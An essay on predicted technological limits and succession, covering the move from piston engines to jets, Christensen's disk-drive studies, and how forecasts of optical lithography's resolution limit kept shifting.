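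Speed increased less than power did. The power an aircraft needs rises with the cube of its speed, so ten times the power makes the same aircraft only 2.15 times as fast. Designers achieved larger gains by streamlining their aircraft and flying higher. Whittle recalled that RAF fighters in 1928 could not reach 150 mph, and by the Second World War piston-engined fighters were flying at 350 to 450 mph. But close to the speed of sound, drag rises faster than the square of the speed, so each additional horsepower adds even less speed.

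It is hard to say how much further piston engines could have improved, because researchers stopped working on them. When the war ended in 1945, the American government's engine laboratory in Cleveland switched to jets and rockets almost overnight. In *Exploring Unknown Technology*, Hansen (1987) describes how John Sloop, an engineer there, went home partway through a report on fouled spark plugs and returned the next morning to a desk in another building and a job in rocket cooling.

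### Where the first jets were better

A propeller engine's thrust falls as the aircraft speeds up, because the engine supplies a fixed amount of power and thrust is power divided by speed. A turbojet's thrust changes much less. To compare them, multiply the jet's thrust in pounds by the speed in miles per hour and divide by 375, which gives useful horsepower. By 1944 the Rolls-Royce Nene was producing 5,000 pounds of thrust. At 500 mph that would be worth about 6,700 horsepower. A piston engine would have needed about 8,300 to match it, even if its propeller were still 80 per cent efficient, and the largest engines of 1945 gave less than half of that. (Thrust measured on the ground flatters the jet somewhat, but not by enough to change the result.)

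Fuel was the jet's great weakness. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards calculated, in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, that a jet at 250 mph would burn four times as much fuel as a piston engine and propeller giving the same thrust. The reason is that a slow aircraft leaves most of the jet's energy behind in the exhaust. If the aircraft flies at speed V and expels gas at speed J, the useful share of that energy is

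2V / (V + J)

With an exhaust speed of 2,000 feet per second, typical of early turbojets, the share is 31 per cent at 250 mph and 54 per cent at 500 mph.

Buckingham's estimate holds up well for the speed it assumed. The Me 262's engine, the Junkers Jumo 004B, burned about 1.4 pounds of fuel an hour for each pound of thrust, while a good piston engine burned about half a pound an hour for each horsepower. With an 80 per cent efficient propeller, the jet would use 3.4 times as much fuel as the piston engine at 250 mph, but only 1.7 times as much at 500 mph. But Buckingham wrongly concluded that jets would never be of practical value, "even for military purposes". Hansen attributes the error mainly to the assumption that an aircraft turbine would have to be as heavy as an industrial one.

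Early jets also wore out quickly. Germany lacked the nickel for the best heat-resistant alloys, and mechanics had to replace the Jumo 004B after 25 hours, whereas German aero-engines were usually required to run for 100 hours between overhauls. Budrass explains that the Luftwaffe could accept this because its fighters didn't last long either. A German survey in 1942 found that a Messerschmitt Bf 109 on the Eastern Front lasted an average of 65 hours before it was lost or damaged beyond repair, and a Focke-Wulf Fw 190 in the west only 25. A fighter squadron had little use for an engine that could outlast its aircraft, though an airline would have needed a durable one.

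Jets first replaced piston engines in short-range fighters, where speed mattered most and fuel use and engine life mattered least. Germany kept developing large piston engines for long-range bombers. In late 1942 American commanders told government researchers that the war would be fought with five types of piston engine and that work on jets could stop, although the army was secretly developing its own jet. When the first jets entered service, piston engines had powered fighters for about thirty years, since the First World War. On long airline routes they lasted until the Boeing 707, more than half a century after the Wright brothers' first flight.

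Airlines eventually had their own reason to want speed, since a faster aircraft can carry more passengers in a day, much as a faster steamer could make more voyages in a year. Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, measured an airliner's productivity as its speed multiplied by its number of seats. Curtiss-Wright, which built the DC-7's engines, resisted jets into the 1950s. Meher-Homji describes how it declined from the greatest aero-engine company to a subcontractor and finally left the business.

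### Did the predicted limit cause the search?

Whittle's thesis is good evidence for Constant's view, because it gives the limits of pistons and propellers as the reason for a new engine, years before any RAF fighter approached those limits. In March 1938, the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt similarly told the German Air Ministry that Daimler-Benz's planned 2,350-horsepower engine would be wasted on fighters, because propellers lose efficiency and wing drag rises near the speed of sound. Von Ohain had been at work for years by then, so the warning helps explain why German industry backed the turbojet, but not why he began.

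Several people also had the idea at about the same time. Besides Whittle and von Ohain, Constant's account includes Helmut Schelp at the German Air Ministry and Herbert Wagner at the aircraft maker Junkers. All four understood aerodynamics and were outside the established engine industry. This would be expected if a limit visible to aerodynamicists had set off the search, although the timing could be a coincidence. But the inventors were not completely isolated from one another. Whittle's patent was available worldwide from 1932, and von Ohain knew that others had tried to patent jet engines. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006) maintains, however, that he did not draw on their work.

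According to the same article, von Ohain became interested in propulsion after a 1931 flight in a Junkers airliner, because the noise and vibration spoiled the beauty of flying. Meher-Homji holds that both inventors saw that high-speed flight required a replacement for the propeller. Both accounts may be true, but if the wish for a smoother flight came first, one of the two men who built the first turbojets did not start from a presumptive anomaly.

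Knowing about the limit was not enough to make an organization pursue the jet engine. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American forerunner of NASA, was exceptionally strong in aerodynamics and had published research on fast propeller tips in 1920. In 1928 one of its engineers, Eastman Jacobs, suggested simple tests of a proposed jet engine. The head of its Langley laboratory decided against further work, judging that jets offered no theoretical advantage, except possibly for "very high-speed military airplanes". High-speed military flight turned out to be the main reason to develop them. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, blames the agency's committee structure and its strategy of getting the most out of existing technology.

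When Langley returned to jets around 1940, its engineers kept the piston engine, using it to drive a fan inside a duct and burning extra fuel behind the fan. Jacobs and colleagues had considered a turbine but judged it too heavy and difficult. The armed services rejected the resulting aircraft design in 1943 because of its weight and fuel consumption. European researchers had responded to the same predicted limit by replacing the piston engine rather than modifying it as the Americans did.

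### Why the turbojet came when it did

Another possible explanation of the timing is that turbines and compressors had improved. Inventors had been patenting gas turbines since 1791, long before propeller tips became a concern, but the compressor used nearly all the power the turbine produced.

When air is compressed to four times its original pressure and then heated to nearly 800°C, a perfect compressor needs about 40 units of work for every 100 that a perfect turbine delivers. If both machines are 65 per cent efficient, the turbine delivers 65 units and the compressor takes 61.5, leaving 3.5 units of useful output. At 80 per cent, the turbine delivers 80 and the compressor takes 50, leaving 30. Raising both efficiencies by 15 percentage points therefore multiplies the useful output by nearly nine.

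Those are close to the figures Whittle faced. Meher-Homji reports that he had to raise compressor efficiency from 65 to 80 per cent and the pressure ratio from 2.5 to 4, and to burn fuel ten times as intensely as the best boilers did. With the components of 1910, a turbojet's turbine could barely have driven its own compressor, whatever theory predicted about propellers. Several inventors may have succeeded in the late 1930s simply because a working turbojet only became possible then. Some of the necessary knowledge came from work on the old engine, since superchargers needed good compressors and the turbosupercharger already used a turbine in the exhaust to drive its compressor.

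Money mattered more for putting jet fighters into service than for building a test engine. Whittle built a working turbojet for less than $60,000. Between 1939 and 1943 the British government gave Power Jets about £1.3 million. In February 1939, before any jet had flown, the German Air Ministry planned to spend the equivalent of about £2.3 million on turbojets and rockets in 1940 and 1941. Without the war, jets would probably have reached service later, though the inventors had started work well before it began.

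Hermione Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016) challenges Constant's emphasis on outsiders and their ideas. Giffard argues that established manufacturers such as Rolls-Royce did most to turn the turbojet into a usable machine. Russell, who reviewed the book for the RAF, found this convincing. Britain made about 745 turbojets by the end of the war and Germany almost 6,500. But Giffard regards the German engines as a crude substitute that the German Air Ministry adopted because it was short of metal, fuel and labour and had failed to develop faster piston-engined aircraft. If Giffard is right, Germany mass-produced the jet more because of a functional failure than because of a presumptive anomaly.

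Budrass disputes this, though he is not neutral, since he also complains that Giffard neglects his own research. But his evidence about fuel is strong. In May 1943 the Luftwaffe's procurement chief decided to switch two plants from aviation petrol to diesel so that the jets would have a safer fuel, which is hard to explain as a response to a shortage. Budrass also argues that Giffard's British evidence supports Constant, because it shows that the ministry and the established firms gave the turbojet low priority until late in the war. Giffard's account of who made the engine usable is compatible with Constant's account of who thought of it.

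A more general weakness is that Constant started from an invention that succeeded. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)* recounts that Robert Lasley, an American steam-turbine engineer, had a gas turbine running by July 1934 but found no military or commercial backer. Few people remember Lasley, and even fewer remember engineers who predicted a limit that never arrived. Estimating how often a predicted limit leads to a successor would require counting those predictions too.

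## Disk drives, 1970 to 1990: when expecting a plateau helped to cause one

Disk drives store data as magnetized spots on a spinning disk. In the 1970s, some disk drive engineers expected the materials they were using to reach a limit, much as Whittle had expected of the propeller. At two firms, this prediction helped cause the slowdown. Some firms moved early to new materials and others kept the old ones for years, so the industry offers a test of Foster's advice to switch curves before the old one flattens.

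Clayton Christensen, of Harvard Business School, reported that test in two 1992 papers. Part I of *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* deals with components, such as the disk and the head that reads and writes data on it. Part II deals with architecture, meaning the size of the drive and how its parts fit together. The two kinds of change had nearly opposite effects on established firms.

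### Density and its components

Engineers measure progress in disk drives mainly by areal density, the number of bits stored on a square inch of disk:

areal density = bits per inch along a track × tracks per inch

A disk with 10,000 bits along each inch of track and 1,000 tracks per inch, for example, holds 10 million bits per square inch. Doubling either figure doubles the density.

The head is a tiny electromagnet that flies just above the disk. In the 1970s most makers wound copper wire around a core of ferrite, a ceramic made from iron oxide, and ground the core to shape. They coated the disk with fine particles of iron oxide in a binder, much like paint. Smaller bits required finer grinding and finer particles, and it was reasonable to think both would soon become impractical.

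The successors were thin-film components. Makers built thin-film heads by depositing layers of metal and patterning them with light, as chip manufacturers do. This process allowed much smaller shapes than grinding did. Thin-film disks had a continuous metal coating in place of the particles.

Christensen found that density across the industry rose about 34 per cent a year from 1970 to 1989. At that rate, it doubled every 2.4 years and grew about 260-fold over the period. Plotted against time, density showed no sign of an S-curve.

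Nobody had a count of the engineering work done, so Christensen plotted density against the industry's revenue as a proxy for effort, which is reasonable if firms spend a fairly steady share of their sales on research. Returns measured this way were still rising in absolute terms, though not in percentage terms, because revenues grew while density kept growing at a steady 34 per cent a year. If the curve was logistic, density in 1989 was still below half its ceiling. A forecaster could then have expected it to at least double again, but could not have worked out how much further it would rise.

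### Two plateaus at each of two firms

The industry's steady line was an envelope curve, and individual firms progressed less steadily with the old components. Christensen traced this progress at Control Data, an American computer company that sold drives to other manufacturers, and at Fujitsu in Japan. At both firms, density with ferrite heads and oxide disks rose, flattened, rose again and flattened a second time.

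Each firm expected its ferrite heads and oxide disks to reach their limit soon, so it moved engineers to thin-film components. With fewer people working on them, the old components stopped improving, as the firms had forecast, and this was the first plateau. But thin film ran late, and the firms still needed better drives to sell, so they went back to improving ferrite and oxide. These eventually reached about three times the density at which each firm had planned to drop them.

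At the industry's average pace, a threefold gain is worth nearly four years of progress. Anyone who had fitted a curve to either firm's data during the first plateau would have put the ceiling at about a third of its eventual level. The fit might have looked excellent. (Sood and Tellis later found that most technologies improve in spurts of this kind and few follow a single S-curve.)

Alternatively, the firms may have moved their engineers because returns on the old components were already falling. The second climb counts against this, since it showed that a threefold improvement had been available all along. But areal density also depends on how accurately the arm follows a track and how well the electronics pick a weak signal out of the noise. Some of the second climb may therefore have come from improvements made to other parts in the meantime, and from what engineers learned while working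 on thin film.

Comparing firms gives stronger evidence that the first plateau did not have a physical cause. IBM switched to thin film at 3.5 million bits per square inch. Hitachi switched at 27 million and Fujitsu at 30 million, roughly eight times the density at which IBM had given up on the older materials. The gap between IBM and Fujitsu equals more than seven years of progress at the industry's average rate. A physical limit should have stopped all three firms at about the same density, so for most of this range they were limited by what they knew how to do and chose to try. Rebecca Henderson found something similar in optical lithography, the printing of chip circuits with light.

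Engineers correctly predicted that thin film would replace ferrite and oxide, but they were badly wrong about when the older materials would reach their performance limit.

### What early switchers gained

A firm that switches to a better technology may not get a better product right away. Of the 15 firms Christensen compared, only 5 beat the best old-technology drives with their first thin-film model. Some competitor could equal or beat each of the other ten firms' drives with ferrite and oxide. Similarly, in the logistic example, a successor with four times the ceiling still starts far behind.

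Early switchers did not make up the ground in sales either.

| Group | Market share, 1981 | Market share, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Early switchers | 60% | 37% |
| Late switchers | 10% | 33% |

The two groups together held 70 per cent of the market in both years, so the late switchers gained the 23 percentage points that the early switchers lost.

Those figures count against the idea that moving first gives an advantage, but they do not show that moving first harmed the firms that did it. Personal computers also spread during the 1980s, and a firm's share depended on which sizes of drive it made and which computer manufacturers it supplied. Fujitsu's case is poor support for a policy of waiting. It had planned to switch at about 10 million bits per square inch, and switched late partly because its thin-film programme slipped. A firm that had deliberately done no thin-film work until the old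 parts reached their limits would have been in a much worse position than Fujitsu, which already had a programme under way.

Part I also found that newcomers did worse than established firms at developing and using new components. Thin film was difficult and expensive, and companies already selling drives had the money, experience and customers for it. Any advantage Foster's attackers had in this industry therefore had to come from something other than new components.

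### Smaller drives and the missing axis

The main disks in the 1970s were 14 inches across. Makers then introduced drives with 8-inch disks, followed by 5.25-inch, 3.5-inch and still smaller ones. These drives arranged largely familiar components in a new way, so they were usually easier to develop than thin-film technology. Yet entrants led five of the seven architectural generations studied in Part II.

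Christensen later extended the count to the whole industry. According to *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory* (Konno, 2026), the total in the 2000 edition of his book *The Innovator's Dilemma* is 116 new technologies since the 1950s, of which 111 improved drives on the measures existing customers valued. Christensen called these "sustaining" and credited established firms with leading all of them. The other five, which he called "disruptive", produced smaller drives that were at first slower and held less. Entrants introduced all five, and no leading firm kept its position afterwards.

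A graph of areal density does not show such a change, and a graph of capacity shows it as a step backwards. An 8-inch disk has about a third of the area of a 14-inch one, so at the same density it holds about a third as much. Christensen's comparison of two typical 1981 drives in *The Innovator's Dilemma* shows what both graphs leave out.

| Attribute | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
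| Capacity (megabytes) | 60 | 10 |
| Access time (milliseconds) | 30 | 160 |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Weight (pounds) | 21 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | 566 | 150 |
| Price per drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |

A minicomputer maker in 1981 would have been foolish to buy the smaller drive, because it was worse on the first three rows, which were the ones that mattered in a machine the size of a filing cabinet. A maker of desktop computers cared about the last three rows, since ten megabytes was plenty for one person and a 21-pound drive was too big for a desk.

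*Explaining the Attacker's Advantage* (Christensen and Rosenbloom, 2014; first published in 1995) calls such groups of customers and suppliers "value networks", each with its own ranking of what makes a product good. Established firms led in new technology, even radical technology, when it served the network they already sold to, while entrants led when it served an emerging one.

The small drives then moved back into the older markets, because engineers improved capacity faster than buyers' needs grew. For example, if a small drive starts with a quarter of the capacity that minicomputer users need, and its capacity grows by 40 per cent a year while their need grows by 15 per cent, it meets their need after about seven years. The larger drive may still hold several times as much by then, but buyers have no use for the extra capacity and start to compare price, size and reliability.

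So the small drive can replace the large one without ever overtaking it on capacity. A forecaster who waited for the crossover in Foster's diagram would have missed the succession. Forecasters also have to plot a third line, the level of performance that buyers need, which differs from one group of buyers to the next.

### Did the established firms really fail?

Christensen's tally of 111 to nothing on one side and nothing to five on the other is suspiciously tidy. He sorted the technologies himself, and Konno, who read 149 works on the subject, concludes that Christensen never rigorously defined disruptive innovation. Without a rigorous definition, it is hard to rule out that knowing who won affected how he classified each technology. The disk-drive cases are less open to this objection than most, because a drive's diameter, capacity and launch date are matters of record. The objection applies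 much more strongly to the theory's later extension to other industries. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* asked experts on the industries concerned about 77 of the theory's own examples, and only 7 matched all four of the theory's main elements.

The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's disk-drive history in the *New Yorker* in 2014. Seagate, a pioneer of the 5.25-inch drive, was slow to sell 3.5-inch drives, and Christensen used it as an example of an established firm unprepared for a smaller product. But Seagate was the largest company in the industry when *The Innovator's Dilemma* came out in 1997, and most of the entrants the book praised later disappeared. Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* replied on Christensen's behalf that the theory can't be held responsible for everything people say in the name of disruption. That is fair,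 but it doesn't address the criticism about Seagate, which was Christensen's own example.

A better defence is that a firm can lose the lead in one generation and still recover. Seagate lost the early market for 3.5-inch drives to Conner Peripherals, caught up, and bought Conner in 1996. *Disruptive Timing*, a game-theory paper in *Management Science*, describes such late recoveries as arguably far more common than the original theory implied. In its model, an established firm may let an entrant take sales while the new technology is immature, then switch to it and share the market, so the firm survives after the old technology disappears.

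The model separates progress available to every firm that uses a technology from progress that comes only from a firm's own experience with it. If the new technology's shared progress is fast enough, it must eventually become the better one. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which technology firms choose to work on. Control Data and Fujitsu discovered this by accident when moving a few engineers was enough to stop one technology's development and, later, to restart it.

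Christensen argued that the established firms delayed because they listened to their best customers, who did not want small drives. *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) tested a simpler explanation, cannibalization, in which a new product takes sales from the firm's old one. If a small drive would earn any seller $10 million, an entrant gains the full amount. An established firm that loses $6 million of profit on its larger drives gains only $4 million, so it has less reason to hurry.

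The established firm may also want to move early to keep rivals out, and its cost of building the new drive may be higher or lower than theirs. Igami estimated the effects of these two forces and cannibalization together, using a model of competing firms fitted to records of disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Igami found that established firms delayed despite having a substantial cost advantage and strong reasons to move first. Cannibalization could account for at least 51 per cent of the gap between their timing and the entrants'.

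That leaves up to half of the gap to be explained by the influence of customers, as Christensen argued, or by other factors the model omits. In both accounts, the established firms did not lack technical ability. Their reluctance had more to do with the products they already sold, which suggests that an architecture may last longer when the only firms able to replace it already profit from it.

### Magnetic disks against flash memory

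Disk drives of every size stored data magnetically on a spinning disk. Flash memory, which Toshiba engineers developed in the 1980s, stores bits as electric charge in a chip. It has no moving parts, so it is faster, lighter and harder to break, but it cost far more per bit. Christensen discussed it in 1997 as a possible disruptive technology. He expected the leading disk makers not to build leading positions in flash, because supplying computer manufacturers would absorb their attention and money.

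That forecast has held up fairly well. Seagate never became a major producer of flash chips. Western Digital became one by buying the flash company SanDisk in 2016, then separated its disk and flash businesses again in 2025.

Flash took over one capacity at a time, much as steam had taken over one distance at a time. A disk drive needs a motor, an arm, heads and a case even if it stores very little, whereas a flash device can use as few chips as the job requires. Flash is therefore cheaper below a certain size:

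break-even capacity = fixed cost of a disk drive ÷ (flash cost per gigabyte − disk cost per gigabyte)

If a disk drive's fixed parts cost $40 and flash costs $10 more per gigabyte than disk, flash is cheaper below 4 gigabytes. When the difference falls to 10 cents, flash is cheaper below 400 gigabytes. These are round numbers, but they fit the order in which products switched to flash, with those that needed less storage going first. In 2005 Apple replaced the iPod mini, a music player built around a one-inch disk, with the flash-based iPod nano. Laptops followed over the next fifteen years, partly because some buyers would pay extra for a computer that started quickly.

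Annual shipments of disk drives peaked at about 650 million in 2010 and had fallen to about 260 million by 2020. Shipments of solid-state drives, which use flash memory, reached some 330 million that year, but the disk drives shipped could store roughly five times as much data in total.

Data centres account for most of the difference. Even five cents more per gigabyte adds $1,500 to the price of a 30,000-gigabyte drive, and much of what a data centre stores is rarely read. In early 2026, Seagate and Western Digital told investors they had already committed almost all of that year's high-capacity drives, as companies built storage for AI. Magnetic disks were still the cheapest way to keep large amounts of data quickly accessible, seventy years after IBM introduced the first disk drive.

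It had also improved far beyond what a forecaster could have expected from the returns of 1989. Density went from tens of millions of bits per square inch around 1990 to more than a trillion by the mid-2020s, an average growth of roughly a third a year, the same as in Christensen's period. New kinds of head pushed growth above 60 per cent a year in the late 1990s, but it dropped to nearer 10 per cent in the 2010s.

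That slowdown has a physical explanation, since heat alone makes very small magnetic spots lose their direction unless makers use materials that are harder to write on. Seagate developed a laser that briefly heats each spot as the head writes to it, but the technology reached the market many years later than planned. Igami and Uetake (2016) describe how mergers and exits reduced a dozen global disk-drive makers to three over twenty years, and their model suggests that competition affects how much firms innovate, at least up to a point. With flash taking the market for small drives and only three firms left, some of the flattening may again have come from decisions about where to assign engineers.

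## Optical lithography: physical limits that kept moving

Disk-drive engineers had no formula for when ferrite and oxide would stop improving. Chip makers seemed better placed because they print circuits with light, and two formulas from optics relate the smallest printable feature to the wavelength. Around 1978, experts used these formulas to calculate that light could not print anything smaller than about 1.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). By 2007, factories were using light to print features about thirty times smaller. The formulas were correct, but the values the experts had put into them later changed.

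### How light prints a circuit

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The manufacturer coats the wafer with resist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A machine called an aligner shines light onto the resist through a mask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern. The manufacturer then strips away the exposed resist and uses what remains as a stencil for the next processing step. In the early 1990s a chip could go through this cycle as many as twenty times, and each layer had to line up precisely with the one below.

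Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so the industry judges an aligner mainly by the smallest feature it can print. In the late 1960s, aligners cost a few thousand dollars and printed features of 10 to 15 microns. By the early 1990s, they cost two or three million dollars and printed features well under one micron.

The fullest study of these machines, Rebecca Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), draws on research costs and sales for every commercial aligner project from 1962 to 1986 and on interviews with more than a hundred people. Feature size fell quickly at first and then more slowly, whether plotted against time or against cumulative research effort in person-years. Anyone who knew Foster's diagram would have concluded that optical lithography was nearly exhausted. Experts in 1994 expected another technology to replace it for the most advanced chips within three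 or four years, but this didn't happen until 2019.

### The limit of 1978

The first formula gives an aligner's resolution, the size of the smallest image it can focus:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

A smaller resolution is better. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The constant k1 covers most other influences, including resist chemistry and how tightly the manufacturer controls the process.

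A larger aperture prints finer features, but the image stays sharp over a shorter distance:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Manufacturers need some depth because a wafer is never perfectly flat, and the layers already built on it make it bumpier. In the early 1980s they wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. The largest aperture that satisfies this comes from setting one equal to three times the other:

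k2 × wavelength / aperture² = 3 × k1 × wavelength / aperture

The wavelength cancels, which leaves an aperture of k2 / (3 × k1). Experts took k2 to be 0.5 and k1 to be 1, so the largest usable aperture was 0.167.

Shortening the wavelength then looked like the only practical way to print smaller features. Most aligners used the "g-line" of a mercury lamp, at 0.436 micron, which gives a resolution of 0.436 / 0.167, or 2.6 microns. Experts doubted that optical machines could use wavelengths much below 0.24 micron, and at that wavelength the resolution would be 1.44 microns. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, and the industry expected one of them to replace optical lithography before 1990.

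Henderson mistakenly calls the 0.24-micron source the "i-line". The i-line of mercury is at 0.365 micron, as Adner and Kapoor (2016) state in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, and 0.24 micron is in the deep ultraviolet. A real i-line source would have printed features of 2.2 microns on the same assumptions. The limit of 1.44 microns stands, but Henderson also says that i-line machines with larger lenses reached about 0.5 micron, which again requires the shorter wavelength. With k1 still at 1, the same lenses would have printed features of about 0.85 micron at the true i-line.

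### Lenses, users and resists

An aperture of 0.167 was also about the most that the leading machines of the 1970s could achieve, because they focused light with curved mirrors, which made a larger aperture difficult. Two unrelated arguments therefore led to nearly the same number, which probably made it seem more reliable than it was.

In 1978, manufacturers began to buy steppers, which use glass lenses and expose a small part of the wafer at a time. Nikon and Canon, Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the business in the early 1980s and improved the lenses faster than expected. A lens with a numerical aperture of 0.43 could print features of about one micron even with the old g-line light.

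Chip makers also learned to manage with less depth of focus. By 1994 the best of them accepted a depth about equal to the resolution, rather than three times that. Chemical-mechanical polishing, which flattens the wafer between layers, later helped make this possible. In *Marching of the microlithography horses* (2007), Burn Lin, a lithography specialist at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, wrote that polishing had reduced the depth required from 650 nanometres to less than 200 (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micron). He listed polishing among the things his earlier forecasts had missed.

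Better resists and tighter process control reduced k1 from 1 to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in research. This helped twice over, because a finer image also needs less depth. If manufacturers require a depth of r times the resolution, combining the two formulas gives

smallest feature = r × k1² × wavelength / k2

provided that someone can build a lens with the aperture this requires. The table keeps k2 at 0.5 and the wavelength at 0.24 micron.

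| Required depth ÷ resolution (r) | k1 | Largest usable aperture | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.12 |

Nobody in 1994 could build the lens in the last row, but a numerical aperture of 0.5 with a k1 of 0.5 gives a resolution of 0.24 micron, close to the limit of about 0.2 micron that experts were quoting by then. They had lowered their estimate of the limit sevenfold without assuming a wavelength shorter than the 0.24 micron they had allowed for in 1978.

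The laws of optics set a limit on the lithography machine only when combined with assumptions about its lenses, resists and users. Henderson argues that engineers had stopped noticing these assumptions. After years of small improvements to one design, they mistook the current performance of the parts for a permanent limit.

Whittle's forecast about propellers, Constant's example of a presumptive anomaly, held up better than the forecasts of optical lithography's limits. A propeller's tips move forward with the aircraft however well its blades are designed, whereas chip makers and their suppliers could change the wavelength, the aperture, k1 and the depth of focus they required. A forecast from physics is safer when nobody in the industry can change the limiting quantity.

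Even specialists who knew the formulas well underestimated how far optical lithography could go. In 1975 one specialist put its practical limit at about 5 microns. In 1987, when factories were printing 0.75-micron features, Lin suggested that 0.18 micron might be possible, a bold forecast that was still too pessimistic.

### X-rays and electron beams

The alternatives to optical lithography had better resolution from the beginning. *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* (Pease, 2005) reports that researchers drew lines narrower than 100 nanometres with an electron beam in 1960 and made a 10-nanometre feature in 1963. In 1977 a trade journal called the electron beam a practical production tool. Another described X-rays as "Optical's Heir" in 1982, and in 1989 a third still asked whether they were the wave of the future.

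IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a ring in which circulating electrons emit them. Tech Monitor's *Oxford Instruments to deliver its synchrotron to IBM next month* put the price at about $25 million and described concrete walls several feet thick to shield workers. One ring could supply about 16 machines, and IBM expected to use it for a new generation of memory chips around 1998. Physics Today reported in 1991 that Japan and Germany had already built similar rings. After running the facility for five years, IBM's engineers still argued in Semiconductor Digest that X-rays were the best choice for future manufacturing.

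Neither electron-beam nor X-ray lithography took over chip production. An electron beam draws the pattern directly, without a mask, and could take up to ten hours per wafer. X-ray machines had no lens to shrink the image, so their masks had to be as fine as the circuit itself, while optical masks were typically five times larger. X-ray masks were also fragile. Meanwhile, optical lithography kept improving. Engineers designed the first X-ray aligners for features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a useful machine had to print features of about 0.1 microns.

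Adner and Kapoor attribute the failure of X-ray lithography more to problems with its own masks and resists. The mirror-based aligners that X-ray machines were supposed to replace did not improve much, which left an opening, but another optical machine, the stepper, took it and outsold the aligners within five years. This is compatible with Henderson's account, because Henderson treats optical lithography as one technology lasting several decades, while Adner and Kapoor divide it into eight shorter generations.

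### From mercury lamps to lasers and water

Optical machines eventually moved to shorter wavelengths. The mercury lamp was too weak in the deep ultraviolet, so manufacturers replaced it with excimer lasers, which produce intense pulses of ultraviolet light from a gas mixture. The dates below come from Adner and Kapoor, and the feature sizes from them and Lin.

| Light source | Wavelength (nanometres) | First sale | Years to outsell the previous leader | Features printed (nanometres) |
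|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury g-line, with steppers | 436 | 1978 | 5 | 750 in 1987 |
| Mercury i-line | 365 | 1985 | 7 | 350 |
| Krypton fluoride laser | 248 | 1988 | 11 | 130 in 2001 |
| Argon fluoride laser | 193 | 1996 | 11 | 90 |
| Argon fluoride laser, through water | 193 | 2005 | 4 | 45 in 2007 |

Every new machine had better resolution than the old one when it went on sale, so the crossover in resolution came immediately. Sales took four to eleven years to follow. Adner and Kapoor explain the delays by whether the new machine needed new masks and resists and whether the old one could still improve. The 248-nanometre machines faced both obstacles. Existing resists could not absorb enough of the new light, and sales took off only after chemists solved this in the mid-1990s. By then a better kind of mask had improved the i-line's resolution from 500 nanometres to 350.

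The explanation fits all ten transitions in the study, but it is partly circular. The study measured an old machine's room for improvement by how much the machine improved after its rival appeared. A machine that stays on the market longer, for whatever reason, has more time to improve.

When Nikon introduced the i-line in 1985, Canon chose to keep enlarging its g-line lenses, and the best g-line machines improved for another six years. This case resembles the sailing-ship effect more closely than the sailing ships did, because we can identify a firm that made a deliberate choice. Canon might have improved its lenses anyway, though.

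Forecasts of the limit also changed as engineers improved existing machines. The industry's 1991 joint plan put the limit of 248-nanometre machines at 250 nanometres, to be reached by 1996. Then the 193-nanometre machines ran late, and companies put more work into the older ones. The 1997 plan lowered their limit to 150 nanometres, and the 1999 plan lowered it to 130, which they reached in 2001. Control Data and Fujitsu had similarly put more work into older technology when thin film was late.

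The next step was supposed to be a laser at 157 nanometres. Ordinary lens materials absorb light at that wavelength, so lenses had to be made from very pure calcium fluoride, which was expensive and hard to produce. The outlook for shorter wavelengths seemed worse. Levinson (2003) wrote on a lecture slide that there would be no optical lithography below 157 nanometres, though he qualified this with "Maybe".

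Intel dropped the 157-nanometre machines in 2003. *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* (IEEE Spectrum, 2004) reports that industry leaders met the following January and chose to keep the 193-nanometre laser and put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. A lens's numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, and the best lenses had reached 0.93. With water they could reach 1.35, which makes features 31 per cent smaller, whereas switching to a 157-nanometre laser would have made them only 19 per cent smaller. Water also let manufacturers keep most of their existing masks and resists.

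Optical physics sets a firmer limit. For evenly spaced lines printed in a single exposure, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, whatever the resist. With water and a 193-nanometre laser, the narrowest possible lines are therefore about 36 nanometres wide. Manufacturers still made smaller features by splitting the pattern between two exposures, which according to Lin nearly doubles the cost of lithography.

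### Extreme ultraviolet

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength it replaced. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Each mirror reflects at most about 70 per cent of the light that reaches it, so at most about 1.4 per cent remains after a dozen reflections.

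Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, showed the first images made this way in 1986. According to *Hiroo Kinoshita* (Hecht, 2023), the audience did not believe him. Researchers at Bell Laboratories proposed a similar project to the American government that year. Reviewers replied that silicon circuits would never need features of 0.1 micron, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). The reviewers misjudged what users would want, unlike the forecasters of 1978, who had misjudged what users would tolerate.

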